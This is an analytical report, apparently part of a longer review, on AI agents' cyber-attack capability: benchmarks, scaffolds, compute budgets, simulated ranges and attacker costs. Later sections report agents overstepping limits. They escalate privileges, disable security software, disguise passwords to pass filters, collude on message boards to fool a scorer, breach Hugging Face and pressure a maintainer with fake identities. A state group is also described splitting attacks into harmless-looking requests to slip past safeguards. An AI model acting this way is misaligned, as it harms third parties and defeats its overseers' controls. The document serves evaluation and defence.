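Epoch AI found a clear advance in exploit building when it combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure that skill, into a single index. The version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic's partners received was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead of the trend. Some early comparisons had shown the two models about level, partly because they used an earlier, weaker checkpoint of Mythos Preview.

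The evidence on finding flaws was much less clear. No benchmark of that skill was still hard enough to separate the best models, so Epoch AI looked at published vulnerabilities from 21 organisations. The number of serious ones was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. However, Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Project Glasswing, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending.

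Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's advantage in discovery may lie mainly in fewer false positives and better judgements of severity. In the example of 10,000 functions, the model already detects every flaw, so a better model would help most by raising fewer false alarms. Cutting the false alarm rate from 67% to 1% would do the work of a filter. Epoch AI attributes Mythos Preview's lower false positive rate partly to its skill with exploits, since a working exploit proves that the flaw is real. Cloudflare likewise found that Mythos Preview's findings came with clearer reproduction steps and took less work to accept or dismiss.

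### One model in several scaffolds

Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* (2026) provides more direct evidence of how much the surrounding software matters. It covers a single type of flaw, a missing permission check that lets one user reach another user's records. Human reviewers had confirmed 144 of these flaws in four codebases. Semgrep measured precision, the share of a model's reports that were correct, and recall, the share of the 144 flaws that it found.

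Claude Mythos had a precision of 80.0% but found only 20 of the 144 flaws, a recall of 13.9%. It ranked fifth of 17 configurations on precision and fifteenth on recall. GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that cost $4.29 a run, did slightly better on both measures.

This is weaker evidence against Mythos than it seems. Semgrep could run Mythos only inside Claude Security, Anthropic's own scaffold, which searched for many types of flaw at once. Semgrep gave the other models its own prompt. A language model judged the Mythos results, while fixed matching rules scored the rest. Mythos's 13.9% and GLM's 16.0% differ by only about three flaws, and the different scoring methods alone might explain that gap.

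The comparisons among the other models are fairer, and the cheap ones did well for their price. Among models without a special scaffold, Claude Opus 5 had the highest recall, 38.2%, at $22.23 a run. GPT-5.6 Luna reached 34.5% at $3.35 a run.

Changing the scaffold made a bigger difference than changing the model. Semgrep ran GPT-5.6 Sol in three scaffolds, and its recall was 6.5 times as high in the best as in the worst. In another comparison, Semgrep's *3.5x more true positives* reports that the company's own product, Semgrep Multimodal, found 3.5 times as many real flaws as a guided prompt to the same model, with about the same precision. Semgrep attributes this to the model looking in more of the right places. Claude Security did about as well as the guided prompt but cost $72.55 per real flaw found, compared with $0.77 for the prompt.

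Semgrep sells the scaffold that did best and built the benchmark partly to improve that product. A scaffold tuned on a type of flaw is likely to do well on that type. The large differences are still consistent with Starace's results on general tasks.

### Which stages still depend on the model

A pipeline can supply the coverage by using ordinary software to split up a repository, track which areas have been searched for which flaws, merge duplicates and rerun tests. Cloudflare found that a single run of its original, simpler audit turned up only about half the bugs that several runs would, so the software also has to organise repeated attempts, which the next section examines.

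A cheap model is enough to detect simple flaws such as the FreeBSD overflow, provided that something else filters out its false alarms. Detecting subtle flaws still depends on which model is used. For the OpenBSD flaw, the models' answers ranged from a complete explanation to a confident denial. Because model rankings change between tasks, a user may need several cheap models to catch what one misses.

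Refutation and execution depend on both the software and the model. Software can reliably run a test and record a crash, but a model first has to write a test that would expose the flaw. If it can't, the finding counts as false under Cloudflare's rule, so a pipeline with a weaker model will discard more real flaws.

Combining several flaws into one exploit depends most on the model. In Cloudflare's pipeline, other frontier models found a fair number of the same bugs as Mythos Preview and explained well why they mattered, but did not combine them into a working attack. AISLE asked its small models how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw despite a tight limit on space. None found Mythos Preview's solution, though several proposed others that Fort considers plausible. Nobody tested those proposals, and he expects that giving the models tools and letting them work in a loop would narrow the gap.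 Repair is not fully solved either, since a few of the model-written patches at Cloudflare fixed the original bug but broke something else.

Fort argues that defenders seldom need a complete exploit, so the stage where small models are weakest matters least to them. Attackers do need one, so an expensive model keeps more of its advantage for them. But they don't need the coverage that Cloudflare's system is designed to provide. An attacker can discard thousands of doubtful alerts, miss most of the real flaws, and still succeed if one flaw yields a working exploit.

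## How larger budgets and repeated attempts raise success

A user who keeps the same model and scaffold can still raise S by increasing B, the compute the agent can use while it works. With a larger budget, the agent can work longer on one attempt, which gives it time to explore and recover from mistakes. It can also start afresh several times, so only one attempt has to succeed, or check each step and redo the ones that failed. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a post from July 2026, calls one long attempt serial spending and several fresh ones parallel spending.

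### Why retries need a checker

If each try independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which is 1 minus the chance that every try fails.

If a step works 70% of the time, three independent tries all fail with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%, so at least one works 97.3% of the time. Allowing up to three tries per step raises the chance of completing 32 such steps from about 0.001% (0.7³²) to about 42% (0.973³²). Because the agent stops at the first success, it needs an average of only 1.39 tries per step.

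The agent has to find out after each try whether the step worked. If a checker tests only the final result, the user has to repeat the whole attack instead of just the failed step, and would need about 90,000 attempts on average for one success.

Without a way to check answers, a user may have the right one and be unable to identify it. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight model, produced at least one correct answer to 82.9% of the mathematics problems in 100 tries and to 98.44% in 10,000. But majority voting and models trained to score answers could not reliably find the correct answers when they were rare. Cyber tasks are often easier to check, because the user can test whether a hidden string is correct or whether a program crashes.

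More attempts also give a checker more chances to accept a wrong answer. If it accepts each wrong answer with probability f, the chance that it accepts at least one of k wrong answers is 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ. At 5% per answer, that chance is 40% after ten tries. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, did this calculation for a model that graded answers in one of their tests. It accepted only 1 of 2,186 wrong answers, so ten tries would produce a false success at most 0.5% of the time.

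### When attempts fail for the same reason

The retry formula assumes that each try has the same chance of success, regardless of earlier results. But repeated tries usually come from one model, so they may all fail because the model lacks a piece of knowledge it needs.

Suppose the model can never do 20% of the steps and succeeds at the others 87.5% of the time, which still averages 70%. Three tries then raise the average success rate per step to only 80%. If each of the 32 steps has a 20% chance of being impossible, the chance of finishing is 0.07%, compared with 42% if the model had a 70% chance on every try at every step. Even unlimited tries would raise it only to 0.08%.

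*Cyber-Zero* (2025) gave small Qwen3 models up to five attempts at security challenges, and their scores rose with each extra attempt. However, it also cites research on software agents in which repeats helped only when the attempts differed and rested on sound reasoning. The agents that Lohrasbi and colleagues studied reworded a failed command but kept the false assumption behind it. A user can vary the attempts by changing the instructions or the model, but that won't help if all the models lack the necessary knowledge.

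An attempt can also build on earlier ones. In RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, one model used the progress a different model had made against the same target, which saved time and money. If nobody cleans up after a failed attack, the next attempt may be more likely to succeed than the formula predicts.

### What doubling the budget adds

Until late 2025, testers could cap an agent's budget fairly low without losing much, because most models soon stopped making progress. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports that this had changed. AISI and Irregular each tested models released before and during November 2025 on some of their private cyber tasks, with AISI allowing 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowing 1,000 turns. Both used compaction or something similar to keep long attempts from overfilling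 the context window.

The newer models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI cautions that it ran too few attempts to estimate success rates precisely, and that it could not fully separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's.

Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points for each of roughly 4.6 doublings. The first doubling takes 2 million extra tokens per attempt, but doubling from 50 million takes another 50 million for the same gain. The pattern can't continue forever, because no score can pass 100%.

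AISI's July post helps explain the pattern. For 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent needed with the time a skilled person would take. Longer tasks needed more tokens, roughly in proportion, although individual tasks varied widely. A token limit therefore works much like a limit on task length. If a test has as many tasks that take one to two hours as two to four, and so on, each doubling of the budget puts roughly the same number of new tasks within reach. The gain from a larger budget therefore depends partly on which tasks the tester chose.

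AISI's rule of thumb is that a task that takes a person a minute needs thousands of tokens, an hour-long task needs millions and a week-long task needs billions. This is only a loose guide. AISI's own fitted curve implies that an hour-long task needs at most 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, rather than the roughly 1,000 times implied by the rule.

### Two simulated networks

AISI built its cyber ranges because capture-the-flag tasks leave out much of a real attack. Ghanem (2025) writes in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that these tasks are limited in complexity, lack realism and represent defensive monitoring poorly.

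The corporate range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps. *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* (Crosley, 2026) describes it as about twenty machines on four connected networks. The agent starts on an ordinary machine with no credentials. It has to explore, steal credentials, move between machines, pass through the system that builds the company's software, and copy data out of an internal database. The other range, Cooling Tower, is a seven-step attack on the industrial control system of a simulated power plant.

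*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne et al., 2026) tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on these ranges. With 10 million tokens on the corporate range, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The 59% appears to be a relative gain, since it would take Opus 4.6 from 9.8 steps to 15.6, close to the average of 16 that AISI later reported for that model. The person running the agent needed no extra technical skill to get this improvement.

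On the industrial range, the most recent models at the time completed an average of only 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps, and no run got past the third. Mythos Preview later got stuck on this range too, but in its ordinary office systems, so AISI did not take this as proof that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

The best run in the study completed 22 of the 32 corporate steps. Folkerts and colleagues estimated that those 22 steps would take a human expert about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack, so the run covered 69% of the steps but only about 43% of the estimated work. In its April and July posts, AISI estimated about 20 hours for the same range and didn't explain the difference.

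Mythos Preview first finished the corporate range in April 2026. By late July, Crosley reports, four publicly released closed models had also finished it, the best in 7 of 10 attempts. The open-weight Kimi K3 finished once in ten attempts in a joint assessment by AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI (2026). According to AISI, no model had finished with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a test that stopped at 10 million would have recorded every model as failing.

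Both ranges are easier than a real company's network. The agent starts with access, and AISI deliberately built a route to the goal into the corporate range. There are no active defenders or defensive tools, and the agent is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks, and says it cannot tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

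### Why newer models gain more

A larger budget helps only while an agent is still making progress. AISI says that older models levelled off because they lost track of their situation, recovered poorly from failures and struggled to plan far ahead. If an agent had a 10% chance of going irretrievably wrong with every million tokens it used, only 35% of its runs would still be worth continuing after 10 million tokens, and fewer than 1% after 50 million. If the risk were 1%, 61% would still be worth continuing after 50 million. Better error recovery can therefore make a large budget worth paying for.

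McFadyen and colleagues at AISI used results from 71 capture-the-flag tasks to look for the source of the gains. Ten models, released between April 2025 and April 2026, had five attempts at each task with up to 50 million tokens. The team counted a task as within a model's reach if at least two attempts succeeded. The estimated chance that a task of average difficulty was within reach rose by 49 percentage points from the oldest model to the newest, and it rose more for harder tasks.

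The newer models also used tokens more efficiently. The team estimated that the newest model needed about a quarter as many output tokens as the oldest on the tasks it could solve. On the 27 tasks that all ten models could solve, it needed about 40% as many. All ten models were still improving when they reached the token limit.

Results on the corporate range were more mixed. Three of the five models tested were still improving at 100 million tokens. Sonnet 4.5 had stalled at a low level and the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint at a high one, although AISI had expected recent models to keep improving beyond that budget. The team's threshold for "still improving" was also very low. A model met it by completing one extra step in just one of its five 32-step runs during the last 50 million tokens.

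A test with a small token budget will understate progress if newer models gain more from a large one. AISI tracks models' time horizons on cyber tasks at an 80% success rate, whereas METR uses 50%. For the best current models, AISI estimates a time horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Among models from the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reports that time horizons doubled every 40 to 50 days at the larger budget, compared with every 67 to 91 days at the smaller one.

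The 14-hour estimate is shaky because, in May, the longest task in AISI's suite took 12 hours and only six tasks took eight hours or more. AISI said then that, without the smaller limit, the models succeeded too often for it to calculate a time horizon. Newer models also do worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test.

### Where extra budget stops helping

McFadyen and colleagues also ran six models on five tests outside security. HealthBench asks for medical advice, Humanity's Last Exam asks expert-level questions, and FrontierMath sets advanced mathematics problems. TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro involve work on a computer or on real software. The table shows the average gain from raising each test's usual budget and compares one long attempt with ten short ones that together use the same number of tokens.

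| Test | Increase in token budget | Gain in points | Success with one long attempt | Success with ten short attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| FrontierMath | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
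| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 67.3% | 70.1% |

The gains on the last two tests are small partly because their usual budgets are already large. METR likewise found little benefit from giving Opus 4.5 more than 8 million tokens for software tasks.

On HealthBench, by contrast, every model levelled off within 16,000 tokens. An agent attacking a computer can run a command and read the error message, but a model writing medical advice can't try it on a patient, so it has little feedback to correct itself with. AISI thinks this explains why extra computing helps most with code, mathematics and cyber tasks. McFadyen and colleagues add that HealthBench scores might also level off because the models lack the necessary knowledge or because the grader doesn't score better answers higher.

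The study tested the effect of feedback more directly by running each of the five tests in two versions. After each submission, the model was told either whether its answer was right or only that it had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, further submissions added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. On TerminalBench, the models achieved 90% of their improvement within five submissions with feedback, but needed up to 14 without it. The cyber data came only from runs with feedback, so the study doesn't show how much worse an attacker would do if they had to judge success themselves.

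Even the version without feedback counted an attempt as successful if any of its submissions was right, whereas a real user would have to choose one. When the team counted only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most tests. The largest drop was on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse.

The large gain on HealthBench from ten short attempts probably has a similar weakness. In a sample of answers, the grader's score was more than 0.2 too high about 17% of the time, on a scale with a maximum of 1, and too low about as often. McFadyen and colleagues argue that these errors cancel out. They would in an average, but the test keeps the best of ten scores, which favours answers the grader happened to overrate.

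On the three tests where agents use tools, ten short attempts beat one long attempt only when the total budget was near its maximum, because each short attempt needs enough tokens to make progress. Splitting the budget also helped newer models less, and on FrontierMath, three of the newest models did better with a single long attempt. If this holds for cyber tasks, which the comparison did not include, an attacker with a recent model would usually do better with one long attempt than with several short ones.

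Performance on some security work also levels off early. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compared attack tasks from Cybench with investigations of security logs. Success at attacking rose steadily with spending, whereas the strongest models came close to their best results on the investigations within about 20 tool calls. Defenders may therefore gain less from a bigger budget for investigating logs than attackers gain from a bigger budget for attacks. But defenders can also attack their own systems to find flaws, and more spending should help them there too.

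### What an attacker could afford

Breunig (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, estimated that each of Mythos Preview's attempts at the corporate range cost $12,500. Crosley points out that this estimate prices all 100 million tokens at the output rate of $125 per million. Input tokens are much cheaper, and they make up most of an agent's usage because its software resends the record of earlier steps with every call.

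AISI published lower figures in July in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Crosley quotes its prices for a 100-million-token run: about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 for the open-weight GLM-5.2, and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. None of these models finished the range. Mythos Preview's list price is five times that of Opus, so Crosley estimates that one of its runs would cost a few hundred dollars.

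Cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed, is the more useful figure for an attacker. At $425 per run and six successes in ten, it would be about $700. This is a rough estimate because nobody has published the cost of a run that finished the range. On hard tasks, AISI found that cost per success first falls as the budget grows, because very short attempts almost never succeed. It later rises because the extra tokens go to runs that have already failed. An attacker with many possible targets would do best to stop each attempt near the budget where cost per success is lowest and move on to another target.

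A lone criminal with a few hundred dollars could afford these sums. Longer operations may also be affordable. At the Opus rate of about 85 cents per million tokens, a billion tokens would cost about $850. In *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, AISI tested models against something closer to a real target, its own cloud systems. One model found a five-step attack route in a test copy of AISI's research platform for less than £150 in tokens, according to Crosley.

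For a single weakly defended network, then, money is unlikely to be what stops an attacker. Getting caught is a bigger problem, because it limits how often the attacker can try. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failed attempt has a chance d of alerting a defender who ends the attack. The chance of ever succeeding is

p / (p + (1 − p)d)

however much the attacker spends. With p at 30% and no defender, ten independent attempts would succeed at least once 97% of the time. If half of all failures lead to discovery, the chance can never exceed 46%.

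Little evidence exists on how large d is in practice. Crosley reports that in AISI's exercise on its own systems, a basic commercial alerting product flagged none of the agent's activity, while a more advanced monitor identified some of it as abnormal. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) put an AI defender on a simulated company network of 13 machines, with Opus 4.6 as the attacker. In one session without a defender, the attacker took over 11 machines in 4 hours 11 minutes. When Opus 4.6 also defended, the attacker still won, but it took 12 hours 9 minutes and controlled only six machines. A smaller model defending barely slowed the attacker, which took over 11 machines in 4 hours 45 minutes. These are single runs, and in another undefended session the attacker reached only six machines in five hours, so the defender's real effect could be quite different.

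Breunig argues that defenders have to spend more tokens looking for flaws than attackers spend exploiting them. Defenders have one advantage, because no one stops them from failing as often as they like on their own live systems.

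## What agents do unasked when connected to real systems

The agents in the earlier experiments mostly stayed inside the networks that testers had built for them. In July 2026, however, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Within weeks, AISI and Anthropic reported that agents in their own tests had also acted against real organisations. Nobody had asked any of these agents to do so. How much harm such behaviour can cause depends heavily on E, the systems and information an agent can reach.

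### How a line of text takes effect

A model with no tools can write a request to copy a file from another company's server, but the request is only text. If software connects the model to a network and sends the request, the server probably rejects it. If the agent can read a folder that contains a password for the server, it can include the password in its next request, and the server sends the file. Any other agents that can see what the first one found can use the password too. The model's skill is the same in all these cases.

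Access that a company grants for one purpose can often be used for others. OpenAI had given its agents a shared login to an internal store of software packages so that they could install what they needed. In May 2026, OpenAI reports, an agent in a training run couldn't reach a file it needed for its task, so it left a note in the store asking for the file. Other agents soon found notes like this and added their own. The shared login let them do this without exploiting a security flaw.

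An agent told to attack a test target may go on to attack something else. Its testers have usually switched off some safeguards, and its mistake is going beyond the assigned target. An agent given ordinary office work may start an attack because that would get the work done. This second case should worry far more companies, since most never ask an agent to attack anything. All the July 2026 incidents involved agents that had been told to attack. The evidence on office agents is thinner and comes mainly from experiments by Irregular.

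### Office agents that turned to attack

For *Emergent Cyber Behavior*, published in March 2026, Irregular built a real network for a fictional business and gave routine jobs to agents based on publicly available models from leading developers.

In the first experiment, a lead agent passed research requests to an analyst agent, which could run code and had an ordinary account on the company's internal wiki. A user asked when the chief executive would step down and who would take over. The answer was in a restricted document, and the analyst reported that it had no access. The lead agent's instructions told it not to take no for an answer and to have analysts work around obstacles creatively. In several runs, it invented emergencies and then directly ordered the analyst to exploit vulnerabilities. The analyst found a flaw in the wiki software, gave itself administrator access and returned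 the restricted information.

The agent in the second experiment stored backup files. Someone posing as a colleague asked it to download a file that contained malware, and the server's security software blocked the download. The agent was likely to stop then, but in one run it found an administrator's password in an unrelated file, used it to switch off the protection, and saved the malware.

In the third experiment, one agent wrote social media posts and another reviewed them. A malicious user demanded a post that included login details from a technical document, and claimed that management had approved it. The reviewer refused in most runs. In some, the writing agent persuaded it to agree, and when a filter blocked the post, the two agents tried different ways of disguising the password until one got through.

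Irregular names four factors that seemed to contribute. The agents had *freedom to act*, because they could run almost any command instead of choosing from a short list. Their instructions gave them a *sense of agency* by calling the work urgent and encouraging initiative. *Obstacles in the environment*, such as an "access denied" message, drew them towards security problems. The fourth factor was *feedback between agents*, in which one agent would not let another stop working on something it could not finish. Irregular says the list is incomplete and that not every case involved all four.

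The experiments show that this behaviour is possible, but not how common it is. Irregular doesn't name the models or give success rates. It also reports no runs without the urgent language, so readers can't tell how much that language contributed. The prompts never mentioned security, and Irregular considers them typical of commercial practice, but an instruction to get around any obstacle is partly a request for this behaviour. Only the wiki experiment began with an ordinary request. In the other two, a malicious user wanted the harmful result, and the agents, on their own initiative, defeated the control that blocked it.

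Irregular's fictional company limited access, installed updates promptly and filtered outgoing data, but it also left an administrator's password in a readable file. Irregular calls this a common bad practice, so its argument that the company had done everything right by conventional standards is generous. Many real companies make the same mistake, though, and an agent that reads every file in its folder is likely to find the password.

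Irregular also cites two cases from outside its laboratory. The first, from February 2026, is based on a Reddit post. A coding agent trying to stop a web server hit a password prompt and found another way to get full control of the machine. In the second, a model collected login tokens from its environment, including one it had identified as another user's.

### The attack on Hugging Face

ExploitGym is a set of 898 tests in which an agent receives a program with a known vulnerability and has to write a working exploit. The agent proves that the exploit works by retrieving a hidden string. From 7 July 2026, OpenAI ran these tests with tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone in its own sandbox. The company had turned off its cyber safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities.

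Some of the tasks had no solution. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw. In OpenAI's own testing, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 make up 22% of the benchmark, but they were 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) traces the main message board to one agent that had concluded its task was impossible. OpenAI had shut down an earlier board in the package store days before. On the night of 8 July, the agent found another way to leave messages in the store and asked for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted almost 1,200 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging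 Face.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the hidden strings without exploiting anything. But they inferred from the published paper on ExploitGym that a second check would read the record of their work and reject any string obtained without an exploit. Hundreds of agents then looked for ways to fool this check. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the second check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the strings.

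To learn about the check, agents looked for records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face. On 10 July, they found login details that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet. By 13 July, the agents had run their own code on 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

METR concludes that the agents' main motive was to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. OpenAI's report puts more weight on agents looking for solutions online. METR's reading fits better with the fact that many of the agents had already decided their tasks had no solution. Keeping answers off the internet would remove the motive OpenAI describes, but agents would still have a motive to investigate the scorer if METR is right.

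The agents often noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. According to METR, they joined because it might help the group's research into cheating, and because they generally tended to help other agents. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's own investigation, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously while it mapped what it could do.

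The factors that determine S also affected how the agents strayed from their tasks. The unsolvable tasks and the shared package store were part of E. A larger B made things worse, since agents that could reason for longer were more likely to use the message board. M mattered too, as about 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. Nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded similar conduct. In one exercise, an agent had to set a social media post to a particular time, but the interface didn't allow it. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward.

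The software and standing instructions around a model had perhaps the largest measured effect. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with those used in its products. If that holds up, the same model can be far safer in one scaffold than in another. But OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safe, and the result doesn't separate the effect of the instructions from that of the software.

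Both reports have other limits. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, most of them far too long for a person to read. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, although that model had taken part in the attack. METR warns that the model's analysis may contain errors or be too charitable. The investigators could not run the internal research model themselves, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report.

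OpenAI had earlier chances to intervene. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents in an ExploitGym run. Staff traced the activity to the package store and an earlier message board, and decided the run could continue. The store failed on 4 July under the volume of agent activity, and OpenAI repaired the flaws it had found and resumed testing three days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI didn't connect its agents with the attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced the intrusion.

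### Internet access by choice and by mistake

OpenAI's agents got onto the internet through security flaws, but other testers' agents didn't need to.

| Tester | What the agents were told about limits | How they reached the internet |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Use only the intended vulnerability | Through flaws in an internal service |
| AISI | No explicit rules on what to avoid online | AISI allowed it |
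| Anthropic | This is a simulation without internet access | A misunderstanding with a contractor left it open |

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted two cyber ranges. AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber filters. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving the system. A review found 19 actions against real people or organisations across ten runs.

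In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It created false identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the change, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real harm from any of the actions, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). These percentages are a poor guide to how each model would behave elsewhere, because most of the actions belonged to one connected line of activity.

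AISI's own mistakes contributed. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the range look impossible to solve within the task, which, as with ExploitGym, may have encouraged the agent to go outside it. But this can't be the full explanation, because agents also went outside the task in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI is also unsure when the agents' reasoning treated the people they contacted as real and when it treated them as part of the exercise.

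After the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have had internet access. It found three incidents in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems during a capture-the-flag task. All three involved a test environment run by Irregular, the company behind the office experiments.

According to BTW Media, the three incidents covered six runs. In four of them, Claude Opus 4.7 reached the same company and obtained passwords and production data. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. In the sixth, an internal model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into an application before it stopped. The prompts had described everything as a simulation with no internet access.

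An agent that attacks a real company under those conditions may have been following its instructions as far as it could tell. The cases are therefore weaker evidence than the Hugging Face attack that agents disregard limits, because agents in that attack carried on after noting that they were out of scope. The cases are still good evidence that instructions in a prompt can't replace closing the network connection.

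Six runs out of 141,006 also don't give a useful rate, because the total includes runs that could have reached the internet but may never have done so. The review was also incomplete, because in August Anthropic found more transcripts with internet access, including a fourth incident, which took place in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the same contractor had built all four tests, and calls this a problem in the supply chain for evaluations rather than four separate model failures. The contractor's error explains how the models got online, but not why the internal model stopped and the others apparently did not.

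The largest of the summer's incidents is unlikely to have been a stunt to show off the developer's new tools, because Hugging Face had reported the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, some commentators suspected that the summer's incidents were a stunt of this kind.

### How agents influence one another

Other agents contributed to the behavior in the wiki experiment, the Hugging Face attack and AISI's runs. In the wiki experiment, the analyst stopped when it met the access restriction and continued only after the lead agent pressured it. At OpenAI, a second agent with a larger budget took over from the agent that founded the message board and handed out hundreds of assignments. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail but would give the others information. METR thinks the group achieved several goals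 that a single agent of similar ability could not have, even with much more time.

AISI's agents did not run as a team either, but one left public messages offering to collaborate and explaining how to reuse the accounts it had created. Later agents found the messages and used the accounts.

Communication between agents can make a rare behavior common. Suppose that one agent in 10,000 would start a message board, and that a developer runs 20,000 agents. If they act independently, there is about an 86% chance that at least one of them starts a board. If the agents had no way to communicate, one or two would stray while the rest kept working, but a board lets the others join. Of the 533 agents that had been on OpenAI's board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part.

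By the same arithmetic, a safer scaffold could help more than its effect on one agent implies. If it made each agent a hundred times less likely to start a board, the chance of any board appearing would fall from 86% to about 2%, and the other agents would usually have nothing to join. The starting figure of one in 10,000 is invented, and a real group might find some other way to communicate. But testing one agent at a time would probably miss the problem in either case.

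### Would ordinary models do the same?

Most of these incidents involved leading models, and the model responsible for most of the Hugging Face attack had never been released. The incidents show that context can lead such models to act harmfully, but not that an ordinary model in the same position would do the same or get as far.

Rule-breaking seems to be widespread among AI models. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* reports that every model in a separate set of AISI cyber tests tried to cheat at least occasionally, by doing something prohibited or outside the task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Mythos Preview in 7.8%. The security company Xbow also told Axios that, about seven months earlier, it had forgotten to switch on its agent's safety controls during a laboratory test. The agent broke into a system, stole login details and used them to explore the target's internal chat and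 cloud accounts.

In AISI's July runs, the five models other than Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol produced none of the 19 actions. They had only 44 runs between them, so their true rate could still be as high as about 6.6%, consistent with that result. They may also have had less opportunity to stray if they got stuck before it seemed useful.

How much skill an agent needs depends on the weaknesses in the systems it attacks. The attack on Hugging Face relied partly on previously unknown flaws, but Anthropic says its models got into the three organisations through basic weaknesses, which a less capable model might also exploit. A fair test would put ordinary models in a sealed copy of the same environment, with the same unsolvable tasks, and count how often they tried to leave it.

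An agent can also use something it would never have found itself. During the Hugging Face attack, a GPT-5.6 Sol agent took a login credential from the message board and used it to read protected data. A weaker model might have been able to do the same, since another agent had already done the difficult part.

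## How attackers have built AI into their operations

Criminals and state agencies have built AI models into attacks on real organisations. These attacks provide evidence about whether scaffolds matter outside the laboratory, but they are harder to interpret than experiments because nobody holds the model fixed while changing the scaffold, attackers seldom publish their failures, and most reports come from companies that sell AI models or security products. Reports also often fail to distinguish between a tool existing, someone using it against a real target, and the attack doing harm.

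### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It broke into "a handful" of them.

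The group had built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The framework split each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to separate Claude agents, so that each request looked legitimate by itself. It also tracked the attack's progress, moved it from one phase to the next and combined results from different sessions. Most of the attack tools were standard open-source programs, such as network scanners and password crackers. The group's own code mainly connected these tools to the model.

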